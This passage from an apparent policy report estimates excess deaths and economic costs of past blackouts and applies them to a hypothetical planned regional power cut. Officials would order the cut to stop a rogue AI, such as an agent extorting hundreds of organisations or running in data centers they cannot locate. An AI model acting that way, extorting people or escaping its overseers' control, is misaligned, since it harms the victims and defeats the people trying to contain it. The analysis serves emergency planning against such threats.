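Heart admissions did not rise, which is odd because heart conditions were among the causes of the extra deaths. Some people may have died at home before reaching a hospital. If so, hospital records would understate the harm of a blackout.

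### Texas in 2021

The official death toll of the Texas freeze rose for most of a year, from 111 in late March 2021 to 151 in May and then to the state's final figure of 246 (Insurance Journal, 2022).

BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending February 20 alone, with a range of 426 to 978. Its reporters fitted a model to weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019, projected it to 2021 and subtracted deaths from COVID-19. They published their data and code, and three outside experts reviewed the work. Deaths from cardiovascular disease spiked that week. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist and statistician and one of the reviewers, later made a separate estimate of 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022).

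The state health department replied that its own figure is a count and the others are a statistical exercise. That is true, and the estimate of 702 deaths cannot identify the people who died. But a certified count depends on what certifiers write down. Karlinsky pointed out that a record may give the cause as a heart attack when the attack happened because a power cut had stopped life-support equipment. Even the bottom of the BuzzFeed range is far above the official count of 246, even though that count includes deaths as late as June.

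Early figures were lower still. During the storm and its aftermath, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) searched news reports and social media every day for deaths. By March 2 it had found 91 in Texas, about an eighth of the 702, according to *Mortality Surveillance During Winter Storm Uri, United States* (Hanchey, Jiva and colleagues, 2023). Officials who had cut a region's power and were deciding each day whether to continue would have only this kind of early count, which could make the blackout look much less deadly than it was.

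### Separating the cold from the loss of power

A severe freeze kills people even when the power stays on, so BuzzFeed News looked at five neighbouring states, which had the storm but not such long outages. It reported no similar spike in deaths there. Karlinsky concluded that most of the excess deaths in Texas probably came from the outages.

The comparison with Oklahoma is useful but rough. The BuzzFeed estimate works out to about 24 extra deaths per million Texans. At that rate, Oklahoma, with about four million people, would have had about 95 extra deaths, which would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in a weekly total.

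For many victims, the effects of the cold and the outage can't be separated. Manjula Shah, who was 85, developed hypothermia at home in Austin and died in hospital. According to the record of her death, the home had no heat. She might have survived if the power had stayed on or if the weather had been mild. The Texas toll includes many such deaths, so it is a poor guide to how many people a power cut would kill in April, though it may be a fair guide for January.

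Nursing homes allow a closer comparison, because some lost power and others in the same storm did not. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,439 long-term residents of 1,174 Texas homes, 231 of which reported losing power or water. Death rates were falling everywhere as COVID-19 vaccines arrived, but they fell less in the homes with outages. The difference was 0.13 percentage points a week (range 0.03 to 0.23) from the second to the fifth week after the storm.

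Downer put this at about 11 or 12 excess deaths, according to Courier Texas. That matches one week at the estimated rate among the 8,521 residents of the affected homes. Over all four weeks, the total would be closer to 44.

Homes that lost power but kept their water showed no statistically significant increase, while homes that lost both had a difference of 0.60 points a week, with a wide range of 0.04 to 1.16. The study leaves out the week of the storm and the week after, when deaths from cold rooms and failed equipment would be most likely. *Association of Texas Nursing Home Non-COVID-19 Mortality Following Winter Storm Uri* (Frochen, Saliba and Dobalian, 2025) covers the first seven days and found a 20 percent rise in deaths from causes other than COVID-19. However, that figure is for Texas nursing homes in general, whether or not they had lost power.

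The clearest evidence that losing power raises mortality comes from Florida, where there was no freeze. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home Residents* reports that after Hurricane Irma in 2017, residents who lost power had 24 percent higher odds of dying within a week than residents who kept it, and 12 percent higher odds within 30 days. Both differences are statistically significant, but the homes that lost power may also have been where the storm was worst.

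### Three counts for Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and caused one of the longest blackouts in American history. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* gives three death tolls: 64, 2,975 and 4,645.

The count of 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria included only certified deaths. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* explains that the count missed most indirect deaths because Puerto Rico had not yet adopted the CDC's procedure for certifying disaster-related deaths.

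The Puerto Rican government commissioned the estimate of 2,975 excess deaths from George Washington University and then adopted it as the official toll. Researchers compared death records from September 2017 to February 2018 with the pattern of earlier years, which gave a range of 2,658 to 3,290. They also had to allow for the many people who left the island, because fewer deaths would be expected in a smaller population. If the population over those months was on average 5 percent smaller, ignoring the decline would have made the estimate of excess deaths about 700 too low.

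The figure of 4,645 came from a survey in which a Harvard team visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died. The households reported 38 deaths between the hurricane and the end of the year, about 15 more than expected from the previous year's death rate. The team scaled this difference up to the whole island.

The survey found only 38 deaths, and by chance it could easily have found 26 or 50 in a different set of households. A count of 26 would be barely above normal, and 50 would nearly double the estimated excess. The published range is therefore wide, from 793 to 8,498 excess deaths. News reports often gave the central estimate of 4,645 without this range, so the survey appeared to contradict the official estimate of 2,975, which is well inside it. A later review of all the estimates put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 deaths by early spring 2018.

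Estimates of excess deaths depend as much on the dates they cover as on the method. BuzzFeed News applied the method it had used for Texas to Hurricane Maria and found 961 excess deaths by October 28, 2017. If the government's estimate is right, about two-thirds of the deaths came after that date, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates use different models.

None of these studies isolates the effect of losing electricity. The hurricane also destroyed homes, blocked roads and cut off water for about half the population. The long delay before many of the deaths suggests that failed services killed more people than wind and flooding did, and many of those services needed electricity. In the Harvard survey, households blamed delayed or interrupted medical care for about a third of the deaths. A third of 2,975 would be roughly 1,000, but that isn't an estimate of deaths from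 the blackout, because blocked roads can also interrupt care and a lack of power can kill in other ways. The blackout probably caused a large but unmeasured share of the deaths.

### How people die in an outage

The certified deaths from Texas give the fullest breakdown by cause. The last column below is a judgement about what would also apply to a cut that officials planned.

| Cause | Deaths in Texas | In a planned cut |
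|---|---|---|
| Exposure to cold | 161 | Depends on the season |
| Existing illness made worse, for example by interrupted dialysis or oxygen treatment | 25 | Likely at any time of year |
| Dangerous roads | 22 | Fewer without ice, but traffic lights would be out |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 | Likely, especially in cold weather |
| Fire | 10 | Likely, from candles and improvised heating |
| Falls | 9 | Some, on dark stairs |

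Of the people who died of cold, 125 were 60 or older. This breakdown probably undercounts deaths from existing disease, because they are the hardest to connect to an outage. In New York, where the statistics include these deaths, they seem to have made up most of the total.

Carbon monoxide is an odourless gas that builds up when people run generators, grills or car engines in or near their homes. Hanchey and colleagues report that hospitals and clinics in Texas treated more than 1,400 people for carbon monoxide poisoning. Almost all of these poisonings are preventable, and the CDC used its early case counts to decide which warnings to post.

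Home medical devices fail within hours of losing power. *Effects of the August 2003 blackout on the New York City healthcare delivery system* (2005) describes 65 emergency visits to one large hospital by patients whose ventilators, oxygen machines or similar equipment had stopped working at home. The hospital admitted 37 of them. It had no such cases before or after the blackout.

A regional blackout would put many people at risk. In New York City, 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses electrical medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. At that rate, a region of four million people with 2.5 people per household would have about 120,000 of these households. Many have a nebulizer or a sleep apnea machine, which a patient can often do without for a night, but officials would have to find the households with ventilators.

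**Dialysis** patients usually need treatment three times a week, so a clinic can often reschedule around a one-day outage. Over five days, a patient would miss two or three sessions, and fluid and potassium could build up to dangerous levels. The machines also need large amounts of clean water. According to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, dialysis centres apparently ran short of generator fuel, water and working telephones after Maria.

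During the 2003 blackout in New York, emergency medical calls rose by 58 percent, to more than 5,000 a day, and calls about breathing problems nearly tripled. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists slower ambulances among the suggested reasons for the city's extra deaths, along with closed pharmacies and the strain of climbing stairs when the lifts were out. These explanations are plausible, but no study has estimated how many of the 90 deaths each one caused.

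### Studies of many outages

A single blackout can have unusual features, so researchers have started to pool large numbers of smaller ones. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* (McBrien, Mork and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,161 American counties and more than 23 million people aged 65 and over during 2018. It compares days when at least 1 percent of a county's customers had no power for eight hours or more with other days that fell on the same weekday in the same month.

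Emergency admissions for respiratory disease were 2.5 percent higher on the day of an outage, and those for heart disease were 2.0 percent higher on the day after. When at least 5 percent of customers lost power, the increases were 6.7 and 3.1 percent. These figures look small partly because most people in a county counted as affected still had electricity, so they don't measure the effect on a person who loses it.

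The increase was roughly proportional to the length of the outage, and McBrien and colleagues found no safe minimum length. The effect on heart admissions was larger on unusually hot days. Unexpectedly, respiratory admissions rose less in counties where more people used medical equipment. Those people may have been better prepared, or more of them may have died before reaching hospital.

*Heat, Power Outages and Mortality in the United States* (Ai, Crago and Mullins, 2025) studied deaths directly, using county data from 2015 to 2019. Each extra hour without power was associated with a 0.04 percent increase in that month's death rate and made the harm from a hot day 3 percent worse. About 750 in a million people normally die each month, so a 0.04 percent increase is 0.3 deaths. If the hours are an average across all customers, a full day without power would mean about seven extra deaths per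 million people.

Other results vary. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite mortality increases of 2 to 6 percent after smaller outages in New York City and about 11 percent after a typhoon blacked out part of the Tokyo area in 2019. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, also about the Tokyo area, found little effect on deaths.

The closest match to a deliberate cut is in California, where utilities switch off lines in dry, windy weather to keep them from starting wildfires. *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* (Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues, 2026) examined these shutoffs from 2013 to 2019. Half lasted longer than 86 hours. In areas where more than 593 customers lost power, the odds of an emergency visit or admission rose by 6 percent for respiratory disease and by 29 percent for chronic obstructive pulmonary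 disease, a group of long-term lung conditions. Heart and psychiatric cases did not increase.

These effects are modest for outages of three or four days. Californian utilities must warn customers and set up centres where they can charge devices, and people can often drive to a place that still has power. The averages also include neighbours who never lost electricity. The study did not measure deaths, so it can't show how many lives the warnings saved.

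### Applying past death rates to a planned cut

To compare blackouts of different sizes, one can divide the excess deaths by the time people spent without power:

deaths per million person-days = excess deaths ÷ (millions of people × average days without power)

Estimates of how many people lost power in the Texas blackout differ. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported a University of Houston survey in which almost 70 percent of people on the main grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours. That would be about 18 million people. *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* gives roughly 12 million.

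| Blackout | Excess deaths | Person-days without power | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 90 | 7 to 10 million | 9 to 13 |
| Texas, 2021 | 702 | 21 to 32 million | 22 to 33 |
| Spain, 2025 | 167 | 19 million | 9 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 2,975 | At least 270 million | At most 11 |

The New York row is based on an assumed average wait of 20 to 29 hours for power to return. The Puerto Rican row is based on the Harvard survey, in which households averaged 84 days without electricity by the end of 2017, and includes every excess death as if the blackout had caused it. The table leaves out uncertainty in the number of deaths, which would put Spain's rate anywhere from 1.5 to 16.

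These rates are substantial compared with ordinary mortality, which is about 25 deaths per million people per day. A five-day cut to a region of four million people, or 20 million person-days, would kill about 180 people at Spain's rate and about 660 at the highest Texas rate.

Season accounts for much of the difference in death tolls, so officials could compare a planned power cut with a past blackout in similar weather. A cut in mild weather would have a death toll closer to that of Spain's blackout than to that of Texas's. A cut during a heatwave might be deadlier than the 2003 blackout in New York, where many people were without air conditioning for only one night.

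Advance warning should lower the death rate, because a day's notice would let families collect spare oxygen and let clinics hold dialysis sessions earlier. None of the four blackouts in the table came with a warning that people could lose power for as long as they did. Texans, for example, had heard that their outages would be short and rotating. Any estimate of how much a proper warning would help is a guess, because nobody has compared deaths in otherwise similar outages with and without one.

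The biggest problem is duration, because multiplying a daily rate by five assumes that the fifth day is no more dangerous than the first. The American county studies give some support for a steady rate, but mostly from outages that lasted hours rather than days. Puerto Rico's low average is weak evidence for a steady rate because it covers months in which many people left, others bought generators and outside help arrived.

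The danger probably grows during the first week, as fuel and water reserves run out and patients miss dialysis. The Texas nursing homes that lost both power and water had by far the largest increase in deaths, and a regional cut that didn't exempt waterworks could put every nursing home in the region in that position. The figure of 180 deaths for a five-day cut in mild weather is therefore probably too low, unless officials keep the water running and move the most vulnerable patients out first.

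## Estimates of economic cost

Published estimates of the cost of the 2021 Texas freeze and power cuts range from less than $1 billion to $130 billion. They vary far more than the death tolls do, mainly because they count different things. Officials weighing a regional power cut against the damage an AI might do would need an estimate of the blackout's cost, and that estimate would depend heavily on the method they chose.

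### The value of lost load

The quickest way to price an outage is to multiply two numbers:

cost = unserved energy × value of lost load

The value of lost load is the estimated cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they wanted and did not get. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, cutting off an 8-megawatt feeder for two hours costs 8 × 2 × $10,000, or $160,000. Regulators use this calculation to decide how much to spend on spare power plants and lines, since an extra dollar is worth spending only if it prevents more than a dollar of outage costs.

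### Asking customers

The most direct way to find the value of lost load is to ask customers. ERCOT hired the consulting firm Brattle to do this in Texas, and Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) draws on answers from 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses. Businesses estimated what a hypothetical outage would cost them, including lost sales and spoiled materials. Households said whether they would pay an imaginary company a one-time fee for backup power during a single outage. Brattle varied the fee to work out how much the average household would pay.

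| Length of outage | Household, per outage | Small business, per outage | Larger business, per outage | All of Texas, per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $7 | $1,268 | $7,413 | $35,685 |
| 4 hours | $14 | $1,928 | $10,524 | $13,340 |
| 8 hours | $20 | $2,976 | $16,985 | $10,435 |
| 16 hours | $31 | $7,281 | $49,404 | $13,581 |

The widely quoted Texas figure of about $35,000 per megawatt-hour applies to a one-hour outage. Its 95 percent uncertainty range is about $25,000 to $53,000. Utility Dive reported that the state regulator's staff preferred $30,000, but the commissioners were comfortable with $35,000. The neighbouring Southwest Power Pool has a similar one-hour value of $32,503.

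More than half of the $35,685 comes from small businesses, which use only 3 percent of the electricity. An average small business draws about 2 kilowatts and loses $1,268 in an hour's outage, which is more than $600,000 per megawatt-hour. For this reason, the regulator's staff wanted to give these businesses less weight.

Brattle also calculated a one-hour value of about $61,000 that excludes large customers connected directly to the transmission grid, because utilities seldom disconnect them in a shortage. A regional cut would disconnect them too, so the lower figure, which includes them, is the better match.

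Surveys can bias cost estimates upward or downward. About 1 percent of the businesses that Brattle contacted completed the survey, and only 36 of those respondents were large. Lost revenue was the biggest cost businesses reported, but adding it up across an economy counts some losses twice. If a bakery sells no bread, its lost sales include the price of flour that the miller also failed to sell. Some of the bakery's customers may also buy their bread the next day, so part of its revenue may only be delayed.

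Households' answers about what they would pay to avoid an outage probably understate its cost. The answers depend partly on income, so a poor family's night without heat counts for less than a rich family's. The households Brattle surveyed would pay an average of about $44 to avoid three days without power, which is unlikely to be the full cost of losing lights, refrigeration and perhaps water for that long. Brattle warns against using its one-day and three-day values directly to plan for long outages, because few people have lived through one.

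Researchers can look at what people spend on generators instead of relying on what they say. But where outages are rare, someone may sensibly decide not to buy a generator and still suffer badly in a long blackout.

### Dividing output by electricity use

Another method, which needs no survey, is to divide economic output by electricity generation. The United States produces about $30 trillion of output a year and generates 4.25 billion megawatt-hours, which comes to about $7,000 per megawatt-hour.

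Golding, Kumar and Mertens, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, made a more careful version of this calculation for Texas in *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*. They valued lost electricity at $6,733 per megawatt-hour for firms and $117.60 for households. The household figure is less than 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the retail price of electricity, so it covers only the electricity a family would have bought and not the harm of being in a freezing house.

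This method assumes that production falls in proportion to the missing electricity. It can overstate the loss when firms have generators or catch up later, and understate it when a brief outage ruins a batch of chemicals or stops a production line for the rest of the day.

### Why the formula fails for long, wide outages

The formula treats every megawatt-hour as equally costly, but in Brattle's results the cost per megawatt-hour is lower for long outages. If an outage cuts off 1 megawatt of average Texas demand for 16 hours, the cost is about $571,000 using the one-hour value and about $217,000 using the 16-hour value. Applying the well-known figure of $35,000 per megawatt-hour to a long outage therefore overstates the loss relative to the survey's own estimate.

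The cost also depends on how many other people have lost power. In a small outage, a family can eat at a restaurant and charge its phones at work, and a company can move production to another plant. When a whole region loses power, they can't do any of this nearby, and water and telephone service may fail too.

The main American tool for pricing outages, the Interruption Cost Estimate Calculator, has the same limitation. It is run by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a government research centre, and covers local outages of up to 24 hours. In a presentation on the older version, Berkeley Lab (2025) acknowledged that many of the surveys behind it were more than 25 years old and that it had little data on outages longer than 12 hours. The version released in February 2026 uses new surveys from 30 utility service territories, according to Berkeley Lab's *ICE Calculator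 2*. Berkeley Lab says that, based on the calculator, a 24-hour outage across all of Texas could cost tens of billions of dollars, but the tool was not designed for statewide outages.

### Modelling the whole economy

For longer blackouts, economists use models of how industries depend on one another. The simplest are input-output models, which start from a table of what each industry buys from the others. Suppose power companies spend 20 cents of every dollar they earn on gas, and gas companies spend 10 cents of every dollar on pipes. If electricity sales fall by $1, gas sales fall by 20 cents and pipe sales by 2 cents, for a loss of $1.22 in sales before counting what pipe makers buy from their own suppliers.

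The results depend heavily on how much the model assumes a factory can produce without electricity. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage Macroeconomic Impacts* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2026) compared three input-output models, each with three ways of measuring the outage. An earlier version (Sprintson and Oughton, 2025) gives the Texas results in full. With the same figure for lost electricity, two of the models gave indirect losses of $130 million and $340 million. The third gave $16.8 billion because it assumed that every industry's output would fall by the same percentage as its electricity supply.

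That figure for lost electricity, nearly 4 million megawatt-hours, also looks much too high. Even a cut of 20,000 megawatts, the largest that ERCOT ordered, would total only 1.4 million megawatt-hours over 71 hours. The average across all nine combinations was $3.24 billion in the 2026 version, down from $4.18 billion a year earlier. Neither average is a best estimate, because the models measure different kinds of loss.

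Input-output models also can't represent how people adapt, so economists often treat their results as an upper limit. Sue Wing and colleagues (2025) tried to include adaptation in *A Method to Estimate the Economy-Wide Consequences of Widespread, Long Duration Electric Power Interruptions*. They asked customers of the Chicago area's main utility what they would do, such as leave home, run a generator or move production elsewhere, if a blackout covered their whole county for days. They then put the answers into a model in which prices and purchases adjust.

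Berkeley Lab, whose researchers worked on the study, reports that a one-day blackout would reduce the area's output over three months by $1.8 billion, or 1.3 percent. That is slightly more than the area normally produces in a day, about $1.5 billion. A 14-day blackout would cost $15.2 billion, or about ten days' output. In a long blackout, people apparently find ways to keep some of the economy going or to catch up afterwards.

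### Whether later days cost more

The Chicago results can be compared with a survey of Puerto Rico by Baik, LaCommare and colleagues (2025), who estimated what a territory-wide blackout would cost customers.

| Blackout | Total loss | Average per day | Average for each day since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago area, 1 day | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | |
| Chicago area, 3 days | $3.7 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.95 billion |
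| Chicago area, 14 days | $15.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Puerto Rico, 1 day | $1 billion | $1 billion | |
| Puerto Rico, 14 days | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Puerto Rico, 30 days | $29 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |

In both places the first day costs more than each of the next few. Some losses happen only once, such as an interrupted production run or a freezer full of spoiled food. Later the daily cost rises again, slightly around Chicago and steeply in Puerto Rico, where each day in the second half of the month costs about four times as much as an average day in the first two weeks. The Puerto Rican totals are rounded to the nearest billion, so this ratio is imprecise, but rounding alone cannot explain the increase.

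Costs can also jump within the first day. RMI's *Power Outages Cost More Than We Account For* gives the example of goods that must stay cold, which may spoil after four to eight hours. Brattle's values imply that each hour of an outage costs more between the eighth and sixteenth hours than between the first and eighth, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Because the daily cost of a blackout declines early on, a short trial of a regional cut would be a poor way to save money. In the model, three separate one-day blackouts around Chicago would cost $5.4 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for a single three-day blackout. But if officials kept extending a cut while inspectors searched for machines, the early decline could mislead them about the cost of the following weeks.

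### The cost of the 2003 blackout

The 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The upper part of that range came from multiplying the lost electricity by costs per kilowatt-hour from studies of New York's 1977 blackout. Those costs include spoiled food, lost production, overtime wages and indirect effects. An input-output study cited by Sprintson and Oughton reached a similar total of $6.53 billion over three days, of which $2.12 billion came directly from the loss of electricity.

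Manufacturers may have made up much of the lost production within weeks. The three big American carmakers had restarted all their affected US factories by the following Monday and expected to make up most of the lost output, according to the Sun Journal (2003). *Economic impact of blackout still to be determined* (Langton, 2003) quotes an economic forecast that the total loss would be less than one full day of output.

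Canadian figures are consistent with that forecast. The Task Force reported that Canada's output fell by 0.7 percent in August 2003, or about a fifth of one day's national production. Ontario accounts for roughly two-fifths of the Canadian economy, so if the whole decline happened there, the province lost about half a day of output. These are net losses, because businesses made up some of their lost output later in the month.

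### Storm damage and lost power in Texas

Golding and colleagues report early estimates that the Texas freeze and outage together would cost the state $80 billion to $130 billion. *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021), an article from the state comptroller's office, repeats this range for storm-related losses. It is the figure most often quoted for the Texas blackout, but it is the wrong one to use for a planned power cut because it includes losses from the freeze.

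The range closely matches one in *Preliminary Estimates of Economic Costs of the February 2021 Texas Winter Storm* (2021) by The Perryman Group, an economics firm. The firm started from estimates of property damage, not from the amount of electricity customers went without, and used multipliers to project a long-term loss of $85.8 billion to $128.7 billion in Texas's output. A disaster modeller's estimate of up to $90 billion, reported in Claims Journal's *Texas Deep Freeze Could Cost $90 Billion in Losses, Modeler Says* (2021), likewise covers both the freeze and the outages.

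Golding and colleagues estimated the cost of lost power alone at $4.3 billion. They multiplied an average cut of 14,000 megawatts by 70.5 hours to get 987,000 megawatt-hours, then applied their values for power lost by firms and households.

| What the Texas estimate measures | Amount | Includes storm damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output in an input-output study cited by Sprintson and Oughton | $0.66 billion | No |
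| Average of Sprintson and Oughton's nine results | $3.24 billion | No |
| Output-based value of lost load | $4.3 billion | No |
| The same lost electricity at Brattle's 16-hour value | $13 billion | No |
| Insured losses | $10 billion to $20 billion | Yes |
| Damage estimate by NOAA, the US weather agency | Up to $27.2 billion | Yes |
| Long-term losses with multipliers | $80 billion to $130 billion | Yes |

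Texas produced roughly $5 billion of goods and services a day at the time, so a loss of $80 billion to $130 billion would equal 16 to 26 days of the entire state's output. Because the cuts lasted three days and many people kept their power, lost production during the outage can't account for all of that loss.

But losing power probably cost more than $4.3 billion, because it also caused some of the property damage. Many pipes burst because homes had no heat, often for lack of electricity. Other pipes would have frozen anyway, and no estimate cleanly separates the two. A deliberate power cut would probably cause some of this damage in January but not in May.

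### A three-day cut to a large region

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that a blackout would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. This works out to about $143 per person per day.

This is a useful check on the formula. Suppose officials cut off a region that uses 25 gigawatts, or 25,000 megawatts, for three days:

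25,000 megawatts × 72 hours = 1.8 million megawatt-hours

The cost is $18 billion at $10,000 per megawatt-hour and $63 billion at $35,000. If people in the region used the American average of 1.4 kilowatts each, it would have about 18 million people, and the cut would total 54 million person-days without power.

| Case | Cost | Person-days without power | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
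| 2003 blackout, United States only | $4 billion to $10 billion | About 40 million | $100 to $250 |
| Texas 2021, lost power only | $3.2 billion to $4.3 billion | 21 to 32 million | $100 to $205 |
| Chicago model, three days | $3.7 billion | About 30 million | $123 |
| GovAI's benchmark | $100 billion | 700 million | $143 |
| Example at $10,000 per megawatt-hour | $18 billion | 54 million | $336 |
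| Example at $35,000 per megawatt-hour | $63 billion | 54 million | $1,176 |

The 2003 row is based on an assumed 40 million Americans without power for an average of one day, and the Chicago row on an assumed 2.5 people per customer. The Spanish employers' estimate for 2025 is somewhat lower, at about €85 per person per day.

Both results from the formula look too high. The American economy produces about $240 per person per day, so even if all production in the region stopped and none of it was made up later, the lost output would be about $13 billion. For the cost to reach $63 billion, the blackout would also have to destroy about $50 billion worth of equipment, stock and other property. That might happen in a hard freeze, but it is implausible for an orderly cut in mild weather.

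At $100 to $250 per person per day, the cut would cost roughly $5 billion to $13 billion. The rows in the table aren't fully independent, since most of them depend on a region's normal output, but they still support a much narrower range than $18 billion to $63 billion. At the same rates, the five-day cut to four million people in the earlier examples would cost $2 billion to $5 billion.

With the 15 percent chance of success used earlier, a cut costing $5 billion to $13 billion would be worthwhile only if success prevented at least $33 billion to $87 billion of harm. The agent that extorts money from a few hundred organisations might never do that much damage, though an AI that could disable the country's payment system might do far more.

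A study by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, described in Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*, estimated that a blackout affecting 93 million Americans would cost $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version of the scenario. The scenario involves damaged power plants that take weeks to repair or replace, so it is a better guide to a deliberate power cut that accidentally damages equipment than to one that goes as planned.

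Warning people in advance would reduce the cost. In Brattle's survey, warning lowered the losses of small businesses by 35 to 45 percent and those of larger ones by a little over a quarter. But more than a third of larger businesses said no amount of warning would help them, and about as many said they would need at least a day's notice.

### What the money leaves out

Most of these estimates leave out deaths. At the rates in the previous section, 9 to 33 excess deaths per million person-days, the three-day cut to 18 million people would kill roughly 480 to 1,800. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, the deaths would add $6 billion to $23 billion, which could easily exceed the entire loss of output.

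Baik and colleagues call their Puerto Rican figures lower bounds because they leave out illness and death, repairs to the grid, and indirect losses to the rest of the economy. Surveys of businesses also miss the value of unpaid work, such as caring for a sick parent during a blackout. Surveys of households may capture some of this value, but only as far as people can imagine the loss and afford to pay to avoid it.

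An estimate for a single blackout also assumes that people expect normal service afterwards. A company that thought the government might cut the region's power again could build its next factory elsewhere, and repeated cuts may slow growth for years, as economists have argued they did in South Africa.

Relying on cost estimates alone could also lead officials to treat people unfairly. By Brattle's figures, a megawatt-hour is worth almost six times as much to a larger business as to a household in a one-hour outage. Officials who used those values to decide whose power to restore first would leave homes until last, including homes where people use ventilators.

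### Stopping only the data centers

Good figures for the cost of stopping an AI data center are scarce. Brattle's survey gives an average loss of $50,180 per outage for businesses it classes as infrastructure, including data centers and refineries. That is nearly six times the average for manufacturers, but the group includes sites of many sizes, so the figure is a poor guide to losses at a hall with hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

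Chip rental prices give a rough estimate of what stopping a computing hall would cost. The Atlanta hall without backup power was built for an estimated 304,279 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, stopping it for three days would cost about $66 million in lost rent. Stopping twelve such halls for the same time would cost about $790 million.

Rent is only part of the loss, because customers may depend on services that run in the data centers. A hospital that cannot access its records could lose far more than the price of the computing. A regional power cut that worked would stop the same services, so it would cause these losses as well as those of everyone else in the region. It would probably also have to last longer, since officials would be waiting for backup fuel to run out at sites they could not find.

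Even if customers lost ten times as much as the rent, stopping the Atlanta hall for three days would cost about $730 million in total. The low estimate for cutting power to the region of 18 million people is $5 billion, not counting deaths.

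## Observed effects of repeated planned cuts

Most of the outages behind these death and cost estimates were unexpected. South Africa and California have deliberately cut customers' power many times, usually with warning. These cuts are the closest existing test of a planned disconnection, although South Africa made them because it was short of electricity and California made them to prevent fires.

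### South Africa's stages and schedules

Eskom, the state-owned company that supplies about 90 percent of South Africa's electricity, began load shedding in 2007 and relied on it heavily from 2019, as its ageing coal plants kept breaking down. Eskom's *Finding and Interpreting Schedules* explains that the company announces a numbered stage, and each stage allows it to cut up to another 1,000 megawatts. Customers check a published schedule to see when their area will lose power at that stage. Most cuts last two hours, or four in parts of Johannesburg.

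The schedule has 16 groups of customers, and the stage number is the number of groups without power at any moment, as Mosillo (2025), in *The Inequitable Impact of Equal Rationing*, explains. The time each customer spends without power is therefore roughly

hours off per customer = hours in force × average stage ÷ 16

The first two columns of figures below come from *Utility-scale power generation statistics in South Africa 2024* (2025), by the CSIR, a government research council. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to them.

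| Year | Hours in force | Average stage | Hours off per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,169 | 2.2 | 160 |
| 2022 | 3,773 | 3.1 | 720 |
| 2023 | 6,948 | 3.6 | 1,550 |
| 2024 | 1,656 | 2.5 | 260 |

In 2023 some part of the country was without power nearly 80 percent of the time, but each customer lost power for a little over four hours a day. Mosillo puts the figure at almost five hours, perhaps because reconnection can take another half hour.

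The crisis has since ended. SAnews' *Eskom continues progress under Generation Recovery Plan* (2026) reports that Eskom shed load for only 26 hours in April and May 2025 and not at all since May 16 of that year. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reported that Eskom had about 4,274 megawatts to spare by late November 2026. Eskom still makes local cuts that it calls load reduction. A committee of the Parliament of South Africa (2026) complained in March that these cuts were hurting businesses and communities, but by November Eskom had reduced their extent by 94 percent.

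South Africa never went past stage 6, but BusinessTech's *New load shedding stages for South Africa* reports that the latest code of practice extends to stage 16 and divides the entire national load into scheduled blocks, up from half in the previous edition. No other country in this account has come as close to a written plan for cutting off nearly everyone, although the code is meant for managing a power shortage.

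### Lost growth

In *Reflections on load-shedding and potential GDP*, Janse van Rensburg and Morema (2023), economists at South Africa's central bank, used three models to estimate how much the power cuts reduced economic growth in 2022. A model that counts the working time each industry lost gave a reduction of 0.7 percentage points. Comparing quarterly growth with the amount of electricity cut gave 1.6 to 1.8 points, and a model that includes knock-on effects between industries gave 3.2. Estimates from banks and consultants ranged from 0.2 to 4.2 points.

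The highest of these estimates are hard to believe. South Africa's economy grew by about 2 percent in 2022, so they imply that it would have grown by 5 or 6 percent without the cuts, a pace it last reached before the 2008 financial crisis. Growth had already slowed to an average of 1 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, before the worst cuts. Janse van Rensburg and Morema also blame corruption, public debt and the loss of skilled workers. Their lowest estimate is also questionable because it assumes that firms have learned to work through stages 1 and 2 almost unharmed.

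CSIR's estimates of the total cost are much larger. It put the cost of the 2023 cuts at R2.9 trillion if Eskom cut the full amount for each stage, and R1.25 trillion using measured cuts. Both figures multiply the missing electricity by a value of lost load of R116,570 per megawatt-hour. By the first method, the cost rose by about R1.6 trillion between 2022 and 2023, more than a fifth of the country's annual output of roughly R7 trillion. The economy still grew slightly, so much of the estimated loss can't have been lost output.

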